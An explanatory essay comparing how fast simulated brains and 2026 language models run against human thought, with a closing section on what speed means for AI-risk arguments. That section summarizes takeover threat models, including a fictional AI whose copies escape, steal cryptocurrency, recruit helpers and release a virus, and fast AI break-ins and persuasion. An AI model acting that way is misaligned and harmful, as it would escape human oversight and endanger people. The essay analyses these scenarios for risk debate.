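The Potjans-Diesmann model draws its connections at random from measured probabilities. Researchers can now also simulate a connectome, a map of the actual connections in an animal's nervous system. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning their design borrows from the brain, with each small processing core keeping its synaptic weights in memory beside it. The model has about 140,000 integrate-and-fire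 neurons and 15 million connections, after merging synapses that link the same two cells.

In the main test, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. Simulating one second of the fly's brain activity took 54 milliseconds with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which is 19 times real-time speed. With steps of 1 millisecond, it took 12 milliseconds, or 81 times real-time speed. A standard program on a conventional computer took 4.4 seconds.

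This test suited the chips, because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active and the average firing rate was 0.1 spikes a second. When the researchers made all the neurons fire at random, the speedup with short steps fell to 3.6 at one spike a second and to 0.17 at 40. Delivering spikes now took most of the time, so at one spike a second, using a tenth as many time steps made the simulation only 1.6 times faster.

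*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) fitted a larger fly connectome onto one inexpensive FPGA. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. On average, the chip took 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, or 1.15 times real-time speed. Completely white images excited the network more and slowed the simulation to 0.92 times real-time speed. The chip updates 42 neurons at a time, so it needs almost 4,000 rounds to update them all. At 80 MHz, it must complete each simulation step within 8,000 clock cycles to run in real time.

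In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and tracks the voltage and the flow of ions in each one. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, according to GeekWire. Fugaku used 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons, so the simulation was slow because of the detail within each neuron, not the number of neurons.

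Human-scale models use much simpler neurons. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues describes two. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

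Lu's simulated neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, much more often than the average real neuron. If the slowest run had the most spikes, extending the trend in a straight line to one spike a second would still leave the simulation about 50 times slower than biology. High firing rates therefore explain only part of its slowness.

We can't calculate a speedup for the larger simulation on LineShine, which had 100 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues report that its main phase took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it simulated.

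### Speed, size and hardware

The table lists the measured speeds. BrainScaleS's speedup comes from its circuit design. All the neurons are integrate-and-fire models, some with added detail, except those in the mouse cortex simulation.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses or connections | Neuron model | Time step | Hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS | up to 180,000 | 40 million | Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | none | 1 wafer | 10,000 |
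| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 131,072 | Integrate-and-fire | none | 1 chip | 1,000 |
| Potjans-Diesmann, 2018 | 77,169 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 12 computers | 0.4 |
| Potjans-Diesmann, 2019 | 77,169 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 |
| Potjans-Diesmann, 2023 | 77,169 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 1 GPU | 3.7 |
| Potjans-Diesmann, 2023 | 77,169 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 35 FPGAs | 20 |
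| Potjans-Diesmann, 2026 | 77,169 | 300 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 2 FPGAs | 1.2 |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17 to 19 |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million | Integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.21 to 81 |
| Fruit-fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million | Integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | 1 FPGA | 1.15 |
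| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | – | 145,728 nodes | 0.03 |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | – | 82,944 nodes | 0.002 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | – | 14,012 GPUs | 0.008 to 0.015 |

Large speedups occur only in small networks, and every simulation with millions of neurons or more runs slower than biology. But the larger simulations also have much less hardware per neuron, except for the mouse cortex simulation, which models cells in far more detail. The 35-FPGA machine has one chip for every 2,200 neurons, while Lu and colleagues had one GPU for every 6 million.

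Feng and colleagues' tests on LineShine help separate the two effects. When they increased the network and the number of nodes together by a factor of 128, the main phase kept 91% of its efficiency. A larger network therefore need not be much slower if the machine grows with it. When they kept the whole-brain model the same size and used four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster. The gains from adding nodes eventually shrink. A half-brain model ran at 93% efficiency on 9,216 nodes but 71% on 18,432, because the machine could no longer complete its communication while the arithmetic was running.

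Progress over time also suggests that a simulation's size alone doesn't determine how slowly it runs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that an earlier IBM simulation of a cat's visual cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons on 147,456 processors, ran 643 times slower than biology for each spike per second of average firing. Lu and colleagues simulated more than 50 times as many neurons, at higher firing rates, and their simulation slowed down less.

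Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the hardware, which handles tiny messages and scattered weights poorly. The physical limit is much higher, because by the earlier calculation signal delays still allow speedups in the thousands. The slow human-scale runs are weak evidence against a fast brain-sized machine, since nobody designed that hardware to run one brain as quickly as possible.

A faster machine would need a lot of hardware and power, however. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has as many synapses as about 330,000 copies of the Potjans-Diesmann model. At 35 FPGAs per copy, simulating that brain would take almost 12 million FPGAs. The simulation would run at 20 times human speed at best, and connections between the copies would probably slow it down. The 35-FPGA machine uses 48 nanojoules for each spike through a synapse. At an average of one spike a second per synapse, the full machine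 would use about 5 megawatts at human speed and almost 100 megawatts at 20 times human speed.

BrainScaleS circuits can imitate simple neurons at the 10,000-fold speed in the book, but only in networks with fewer synapses than a fly's brain. The highest speedup among the digital simulations in the table is 81, for a mostly silent network.

None of these simulations reproduces human thought. Researchers judge the Potjans-Diesmann model by statistics such as how often and how irregularly its neurons fire. The simulated cerebellum reproduced signals for a reflex that moves the eyes, and Lu and colleagues matched some patterns in brain scans. The human models also lack a real wiring diagram. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged in enough detail to trace its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Most of the models can't learn either, and Senk and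 colleagues expect simulations to run more slowly once they include learning.

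## Checking the estimate against language models

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models. These are artificial neural networks that have learned to continue text. They don't simulate biological neurons, so the number of operations needed to simulate a spike doesn't affect their speed. But they write code, answer questions and work through problems, so their speed can be compared with a person's at the same work.

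### One token after another

A language model handles text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. To write, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, divides the model's work into two stages. (Cerebras makes AI chips.) In the first, prefill, the model processes the user's prompt. A chip can work on all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer, and it normally can't start on a token until it has chosen the previous one.

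Producing each token also takes a sequence of steps, because a large model has about a hundred layers that run one after another. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by grids of weights and passes the results to the next. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 100,000 layer computations in a row.

Some systems produce more than one token per pass through the layers. In one method that Talpade lists, a small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. If it keeps three per pass on average, it generates text up to three times as fast.

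Diffusion models don't generate text in left-to-right order. An explanation quoted in Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, a programmer's dated notes on fast models, describes a model that starts with all blanks and fills in perhaps a tenth of them on each pass. It then finishes the text in ten passes, whatever the length. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 857 tokens a second in May 2025. Its successor, DiffusionGemma, generated 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds in June 2026, or about 550 a second. Google compared Gemini Diffusion with one of its cheapest ordinary models, so neither speed is much evidence of how fast the most capable systems can run.

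### Erdil's 50 tokens a second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil calculates how long these sequences take on Nvidia's A100 chip. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, because of waits for the caches and the time it takes to start each piece of work. One that is large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. With 100 layers and two multiplications in a row in each:

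time per token = 100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

speed = 1 second / 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens a second

Two multiplications per layer is a low count because it covers only the "feedforward" step. A standard layer first performs attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, but Erdil assumes a design that does both steps at the same time. The 50 tokens are for a single text, and the chip can work on many users' texts during the same 20 milliseconds.

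The weak point in this argument is the 100 microseconds. A company that rents out chips wants them to be busy, but nothing forces it to wait until they are. With Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds:

time per token = 100 × 2 × 4.5 microseconds = 0.9 milliseconds

speed ≈ 1,100 tokens a second

This second figure is too optimistic for one GPU because it leaves out most of the time it takes to fetch the weights. Reading 70 billion one-byte weights at 4 terabytes a second takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits a single chip to 57 tokens a second. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, the limit rises to about 460 tokens a second, though the time they spend combining their results lowers it. So 50 tokens a second fairly described economical service on the GPUs of the time, but it was not a limit on how fast a language model could write.

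### How fast the models write in 2026

Ordinary service has stayed close to Erdil's figure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has published speeds of 45, 54 and 71 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, where the model reasons longest before answering. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62 tokens a second. Smaller models are faster. Google's mid-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash writes 204 tokens a second, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

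The companies also sell faster versions of the same models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported up to eight times the standard speed for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Eight times 45 to 71 tokens a second is 360 to 570, so models running on GPUs can also write far more than 50 tokens a second.

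Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times faster. If its normal speed is close to that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fast mode reaches about 155 tokens a second. A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, which saves time even if each token takes as long as before.

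The table adds some smaller or older models from Willison's notes. The figures for the fast services come from the companies that sell those services, and most are peak speeds.

| Model | Service or hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Standard | 45 to 71 | 14 to 22 ms |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Standard | 62 | 16 ms |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Standard | 204 | 4.9 ms |
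| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Blackwell GPUs | about 360 to 570 | 1.8 to 2.8 ms |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,200 | 0.8 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights | Cerebras | 2,000 | 0.5 ms |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Taalas, weights built into the chip | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |

When a model writes faster, whole tasks speed up by a smaller factor. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that in Cerebras's own test, the Ultrafast version completed a set of office tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard one. If it really wrote 14 times faster throughout, writing must have taken up about 88% of the original time, and the other 12% went to steps such as running tools and processing prompts. Even infinitely fast writing would then have made these tasks only about nine times faster.

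### Keeping the weights on the chip

A GPU has to fetch a model's weights from its memory chips again for every token, or every batch of tokens it processes together. Cerebras avoids this by making one chip from a whole wafer of silicon. Willison says the chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 processing cores. Er says it has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory, spread out among the cores. The weights stay where they are, and only the numbers that describe the current token, perhaps tens of kilobytes, have to move.

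A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and sends its results to the next. This pipeline works on many users' tokens at once.

Talpade gives the wafer's memory bandwidth as tens of petabytes a second (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), or 5,400 times that of one of Nvidia's current GPUs. Suppose it is 20 petabytes a second and a model has a trillion one-byte weights, enough to fill 23 wafers. Reading all of them in sequence takes:

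1 terabyte / 20 petabytes per second = 50 microseconds

That would allow 20,000 tokens a second. Many models need even less time per token because they use only some of their weights for each one. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, uses 35 billion of its 480 billion.

OpenAI's 750 tokens a second is far below this limit, and it is only 14 times the standard speed, despite 5,400 times the bandwidth. This is partly because a GPU service already spreads a large model over many chips, which read their memories at the same time. The rest of the gap is probably due to other delays, which limit the speed once the weights arrive quickly. The cores have to combine partial sums from across the wafer in every layer, and the wafers have to pass messages to one another.

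Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them. It announced in February 2026 that its chip runs Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 17,000 tokens a second. Cerebras ran the same model at 1,800 tokens a second in August 2024. But a Taalas chip can run only the model it was built for, and Llama 3.1 was 19 months old by the time of the announcement. Taalas also rounded the weights heavily, to 3 or 6 bits each.

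Fast service costs more because fewer users share the hardware, so each pays for more of the chip's time. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison noted that 2.5 times the speed cost six times the normal price. For Fable 5.2, the same speedup costs only twice the normal price.

### What counts as human speed

To turn tokens per second into a speedup, we need a human speed to compare with, such as speaking or reading speed. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and read at about 240, or 5.3 tokens a second. The 50 tokens a second that Erdil calls "not too far from human reading speed" is 2,250 words a minute, roughly nine times the usual reading rate. Reading is also an awkward comparison for a model's writing speed, because models read much faster than they write.

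A comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggests a writing speed of one word a second for someone typing quickly, which is 1.3 tokens a second.

*Ultra Instinct*, an essay on fast-reacting AI by a researcher at the robotics company 1X, uses information theory to reach a still lower figure of one token a second. It starts from an estimate, popularized by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but consciously process only about 10. The essay counts 10 bits as one token because that is what it takes to choose one from a vocabulary of 1,024.

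The conversion is approximate. In ordinary English, most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so each adds only about one bit of information. A four-letter token then carries about 4 bits, and 10 bits a second is about 2.5 tokens a second.

Silent thought may be faster than any of these. We might assume 10 tokens a second, three times the speed of speech, but this is a guess, because nobody can count the tokens in a thought and much of what people think isn't in words.

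| Human yardstick | Tokens per second | Speedup of a model at 60 tokens/s | At 750 | At 2,000 | At 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent thought (assumed) | 10 | 6 | 75 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Reading | 5.3 | 11 | 140 | 380 | 3,200 |
| Speech | 3.3 | 18 | 225 | 600 | 5,100 |
| Fast typing | 1.3 | 45 | 560 | 1,500 | 13,000 |
| 10 bits a second, as one token | 1 | 60 | 750 | 2,000 | 17,000 |

A leading model in ordinary service is therefore 6 to 60 times as fast as a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is 75 to 750 times as fast. The choice of measure for human speed changes the result by a factor of ten, about as much as switching from standard service to Ultrafast. Only the smallest model in the table is more than 10,000 times as fast as a person, and only if we compare it with typing or with 10 bits a second.

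Comparing layers with neurons gives a similar result without counting words. By the hundred-step argument, a signal in the brain passes through about 100 neurons in a row in half a second. At 750 tokens a second, a model runs about 100 layers in 1.3 milliseconds, which is 375 times faster. At 50 tokens a second, it is 25 times faster. But a layer and a neuron do very different things, so this comparison is no more reliable than the others.

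#### Reaction time

Language models can be slower than people to start answering. *Ultra Instinct* puts the pace of natural conversation at 5 to 10 exchanges of signals a second, so a good listener reacts within 100 to 200 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra takes 2.46 seconds to start answering even at its lowest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the wait is 214 seconds at the highest setting. The model spends most of that time writing out its reasoning. At 45 to 71 tokens a second, it could write roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens in 214 seconds. A person who thought at 10 tokens a second would need 16 to 25 minutes for as many.

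#### Arithmetic as a yardstick

Erdil prefers to compare amounts of arithmetic. One pass through a language model of the time took 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOPs. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so Erdil concludes that these models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

By this measure, even Ultrafast service might not be faster than a brain. At 10¹² FLOPs per token, generating 750 tokens a second takes 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with perhaps 10¹⁵ for a brain. But someone waiting for an answer cares when it arrives, which the amount of arithmetic doesn't determine. Erdil's comparison is more useful as a warning about how much thought a token represents. The brain of a person who types a word a second would use about a thousand times as many FLOPs per word as the model uses per token. Either most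 of the brain's arithmetic contributes nothing to the word, or less thought goes into each of the model's tokens.

### Speed against quality

Erdil's main objection to counting tokens is that a worse model can produce them faster. A model with fewer layers takes less time per token, and GPT-3.5 was faster than the more capable GPT-4. Erdil argued in the comments that the same logic would imply that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

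One commenter had pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer can write, but conceded that most of what models could write at the time was routine. Another accepted that a calculator is faster than a person at the things it can do. On this view, we should compare how long people and machines take to do the same tasks, preferably the hardest ones both can manage. The second commenter thought language models were 10 to 100 times faster than people by this measure. A single number seems wrong to me here, since the ratio will differ from task to task, but comparing times on the same tasks is much better than comparing tokens alone.

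Speed does trade off against quality when the hardware and the budget stay the same. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generates over 1,200 tokens a second, is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the slower model's drawing was much better. Models also trade speed for quality by reasoning for longer. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of intelligence and takes 19.2 minutes per task. One setting lower, it scores 55 and takes 9.4 minutes. It generates tokens at nearly the same speed in both settings, so almost all the extra time goes into additional work.

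Better hardware can raise speed without lowering quality. Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model with the same capabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is the standard model on different chips. Hardware made a similar difference in chess. According to a comment on Erdil's post, chess programs on home computers in 1997 needed far more thinking time than the best human players to play as well. Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without the extra time.

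Still, the leading models' ordinary speed has hardly changed from Erdil's 50 tokens a second, though they have become far more capable. Companies have evidently put most of the gains from better chips into more capable models and cheaper service. Erdil's trade-off is therefore a good guide to the speed customers normally get, but not to how fast a given model could run if someone paid for speed.

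### How much time is left to save

At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. A chip that runs a billion cycles a second completes 1.33 million cycles in that time, or about 6,700 for each of Erdil's 200 multiplications.

The arithmetic needs far fewer. Suppose each result in a multiplication is the sum of 16,384 products. With enough hardware, a chip can calculate all the products at once and add them in pairs in 14 rounds, which makes 15 steps in a row. At eight cycles per step:

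200 × 15 × 8 = 24,000 cycles = 24 microseconds

That would allow about 42,000 tokens a second, or 4,200 times human speed if people think at 10 tokens a second. The estimate leaves out attention and the time signals spend in wires, so a real machine would be slower. But the Taalas chip gets fairly close. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which has 32 layers, the same calculation gives a chain of 7,680 cycles per token. The chip runs the model at 17,000 tokens a second, so each token takes as long as 59,000 cycles at a billion cycles a second, about eight times the estimate.

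*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists ten ways to save more time. The starting point is a demonstration in which a Cerebras machine wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. Several of the proposals make the hardware faster:

- run the chips at higher clock speeds, with more aggressive cooling
- design a chip for language models alone, or build one model's weights into it
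- retrain the model until it becomes a single mass of logic gates without separate layers
- replace electronics with light

Other proposals reduce the work the model has to do. Engineers could merge several layers into one wide layer, use fewer bits per weight or let the model stop early when a token is easy to predict. They could train it to reason in fewer words, or in lists of numbers that are never turned into words. A programming language designed for models would let them write a whole program in very few tokens. A system could also prepare replies to a user's likely answers while it waits for the real one.

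Gwern guesses that all this together might cut the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. At 1,500 tokens a second, the original program could have been at most 2,250 tokens long. Writing that many in 10 milliseconds would take 225,000 tokens a second, five times the limit calculated above for a model with 100 layers. The Taalas chip could write 170 tokens in that time. Reaching 10 milliseconds would therefore require either much shorter programs as well as faster chips, or a model with a far shorter chain of steps.

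The savings also overlap. A chip that no longer fetches weights gains less from rounding them to fewer bits, and merging layers saves nothing in a model that has none. Several of the changes would make the model worse. Gwern proposes running ten copies in parallel and having another pick the best result, which might match a model ten times as large and would add little waiting time. This helps most when a good answer is easy to recognise and the copies try different things, but Gwern acknowledges that their attempts tend to be too alike unless training encourages variety. All ten may also fail if the problem is too hard for the small model.

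## What a speed advantage would change in arguments about AI risk

At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would get through a year of thought in 53 minutes. If such a machine turned against people, they might have no time to respond. How little time they would have depends heavily on the speedup:

| Speedup | Time for a year of thought | Thought completed in 8 hours | Thought completed in a week |
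|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 days | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 33 days | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 11 months | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 9 years | 190 years |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a simulated brain on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times human speed, such a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He adds that it would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

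Yudkowsky and Soares treat speed as one advantage among several. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that machines could also work without sleep, copy themselves and share experiences, and might think better. They argue that strong superiority in just one or two of these ways may be decisive. As evidence, they cite groups such as the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated others with fairly small advantages in technology and planning. By that reasoning, their case doesn't need a 10,000-fold speedup.

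### How much speed each argument needs

Whether people could respond in time depends on how long they take and how much thought the machine's plan requires:

speedup needed = thinking time the plan requires / time people take to respond

If a plan would take a human a year of thought, an AI would have to think about 52 times faster than a human to finish it in the week people might need to respond. It would have to think 365 times faster if they needed a day, and almost 9,000 times faster if they needed only an hour. Governments usually take at least days to agree on how to handle something unfamiliar, so a speedup of a few hundred would often be enough. Automatic defences can react in seconds, but the outcome then no longer depends on how much faster the AI thinks than people do.

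A small speed advantage can be enough to win a direct contest, even for a machine that isn't clever. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a trading program that wins most trades by being a nanosecond faster than its rivals. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock, paper, scissors by seeing its opponent's choice and reacting in time. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react, so a machine ten times faster already has the advantage. But these contests reward quick reactions, and today's language models often take seconds to begin an answer.

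Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, assumes a much smaller speed advantage than the one in the book. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this range on the AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

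In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the idea to risk by asking what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared in one country. He mentions AI working hundreds of times faster than people, but in the thought experiment the country takes only ten "cognitive actions" for each of ours. He still thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His argument needs only a tenfold speedup because it also assumes that the geniuses are exceptionally able and that there are millions of them.

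Even the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't rely on an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than humans. In Scott Alexander's summary for Astral Codex Ten, an AI called Sable becomes much smarter by using more GPUs at once. Copies of it escape, steal cryptocurrency, recruit human helpers and set up laboratories. Sable then releases a virus that gives people cancer a month later, and humanity hands over more and more computing power in the search for cures. Thinking faster would not shorten that month, though at 10,000 times human speed Sable could do more than 800 years' worth of thinking during it.

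### When the world sets the pace

That month is an example of the main objection to arguments from speed. Experiments, factories and other people all take time, and a faster mind still has to wait for them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect on a whole project:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and s is the speedup of the thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of thinking and 10 of waiting. At a speedup of 100, the thinking takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9, so the project is about 9 times faster. At a speedup of 10,000, the thinking takes 13 minutes, but the project still takes about 10 days, so it is only about 10 times faster.

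| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99 | 5,000 |

A 10,000-fold speedup of thought makes a project many times faster than a 100-fold speedup would only if waiting takes up much less than 1% of the project's original time. If a year-long project includes 53 minutes of waiting that faster thought can't shorten, the 10,000-fold speedup makes the project only about 5,000 times faster.

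Many physical projects involve far more waiting than that. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, points out that a chip takes three months to manufacture, with people barely involved. Cheap shipping from China takes another three weeks. At 10,000 times human speed, the three months of manufacturing would be equivalent to 2,500 years of human thought.

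Amodei lists other limits. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Laws and habits also slow progress. In a reply on Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are tighter constraints.

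Yudkowsky and Soares accept the basic point in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

### Reducing the wait

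Their main reply is that thinking can replace some of the waiting. A fast thinker could find the answer in old data, use a simulation, or run many quick tests at once instead of one slow one. It could also build something that works whichever theory is right. In the 100-day project, cutting the waiting from ten days to one would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity. Astronomers didn't test Einstein's theory on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers could have accepted it sooner. The example works because the data already existed. Extra thought helps much less when several theories fit all the existing measurements.

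Their other example, the Human Genome Project, gives weaker support. Its leaders expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years (13%) early. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, so the project could have gone much faster with those tools from the start. But scientists first had to develop the methods, and we can't tell how much of that time they spent thinking.

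A better example from Amodei is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this kind could come at least ten times as fast, partly because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another. A speedup of that size would be a huge change, but far smaller than 10,000-fold.

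A fast thinker could also speed up experiments. A comment on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay, argues that humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than human workers, and that nanotechnology could go further. Robots can shorten the time between steps, but they can't make a mouse age faster. Existing factories would also have to build the robots first, at the speed they work now.

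Some work involves very little waiting in the first place:

- Mathematicians mostly need time to think. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times faster, and expects progress to be more than 1,000 times faster.
- Programmers have to wait for tests and other software to run, but they can often make those faster too.
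- Attackers who break into computers have to wait for messages to cross the internet. Suppose an attack takes a month of thought and 1,000 exchanges in a row, each lasting 0.2 seconds. At 100 times human speed it takes about seven hours, and at 10,000 times about eight minutes.
- Someone trying to persuade a person has to wait for that person to listen and reply. But a one-second pause would give a machine nearly three hours to plan its next sentence at 10,000 times human speed, compared with 100 seconds at 100 times.

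In the break-in example, the full 10,000-fold speedup would matter, because a security team might stop an attack within seven hours but probably not within eight minutes.

For most of the technologies in stories about AI takeover, the share of development time that would be spent waiting is unknown. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how good AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, such as a self-replicating space probe, and specifying the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control. Someone who estimated the share of waiting in such a project could then use Amdahl's law to calculate whether faster AI workers would help.

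### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from two other kinds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice can't do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares speed and collective superintelligence on the task of finding a fact online. A person who thinks ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Quality also differs from speed, since a chimpanzee's brain running 10,000 times faster still wouldn't prove theorems.

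Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. But in the short run they suit different jobs. Many copies of an AI can talk to a million people at once or search a million files for security flaws, but they can't speed up an argument in which every step depends on the last.

A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running them faster. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine an AI company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. They suppose each researcher needs a fifth of a chip at human speed, or ten chips at 50 times human speed. The last row of the table extends their figures to the speedup in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

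| Speed of each researcher | H100s per researcher | Researchers on 2 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 million |
| 50 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

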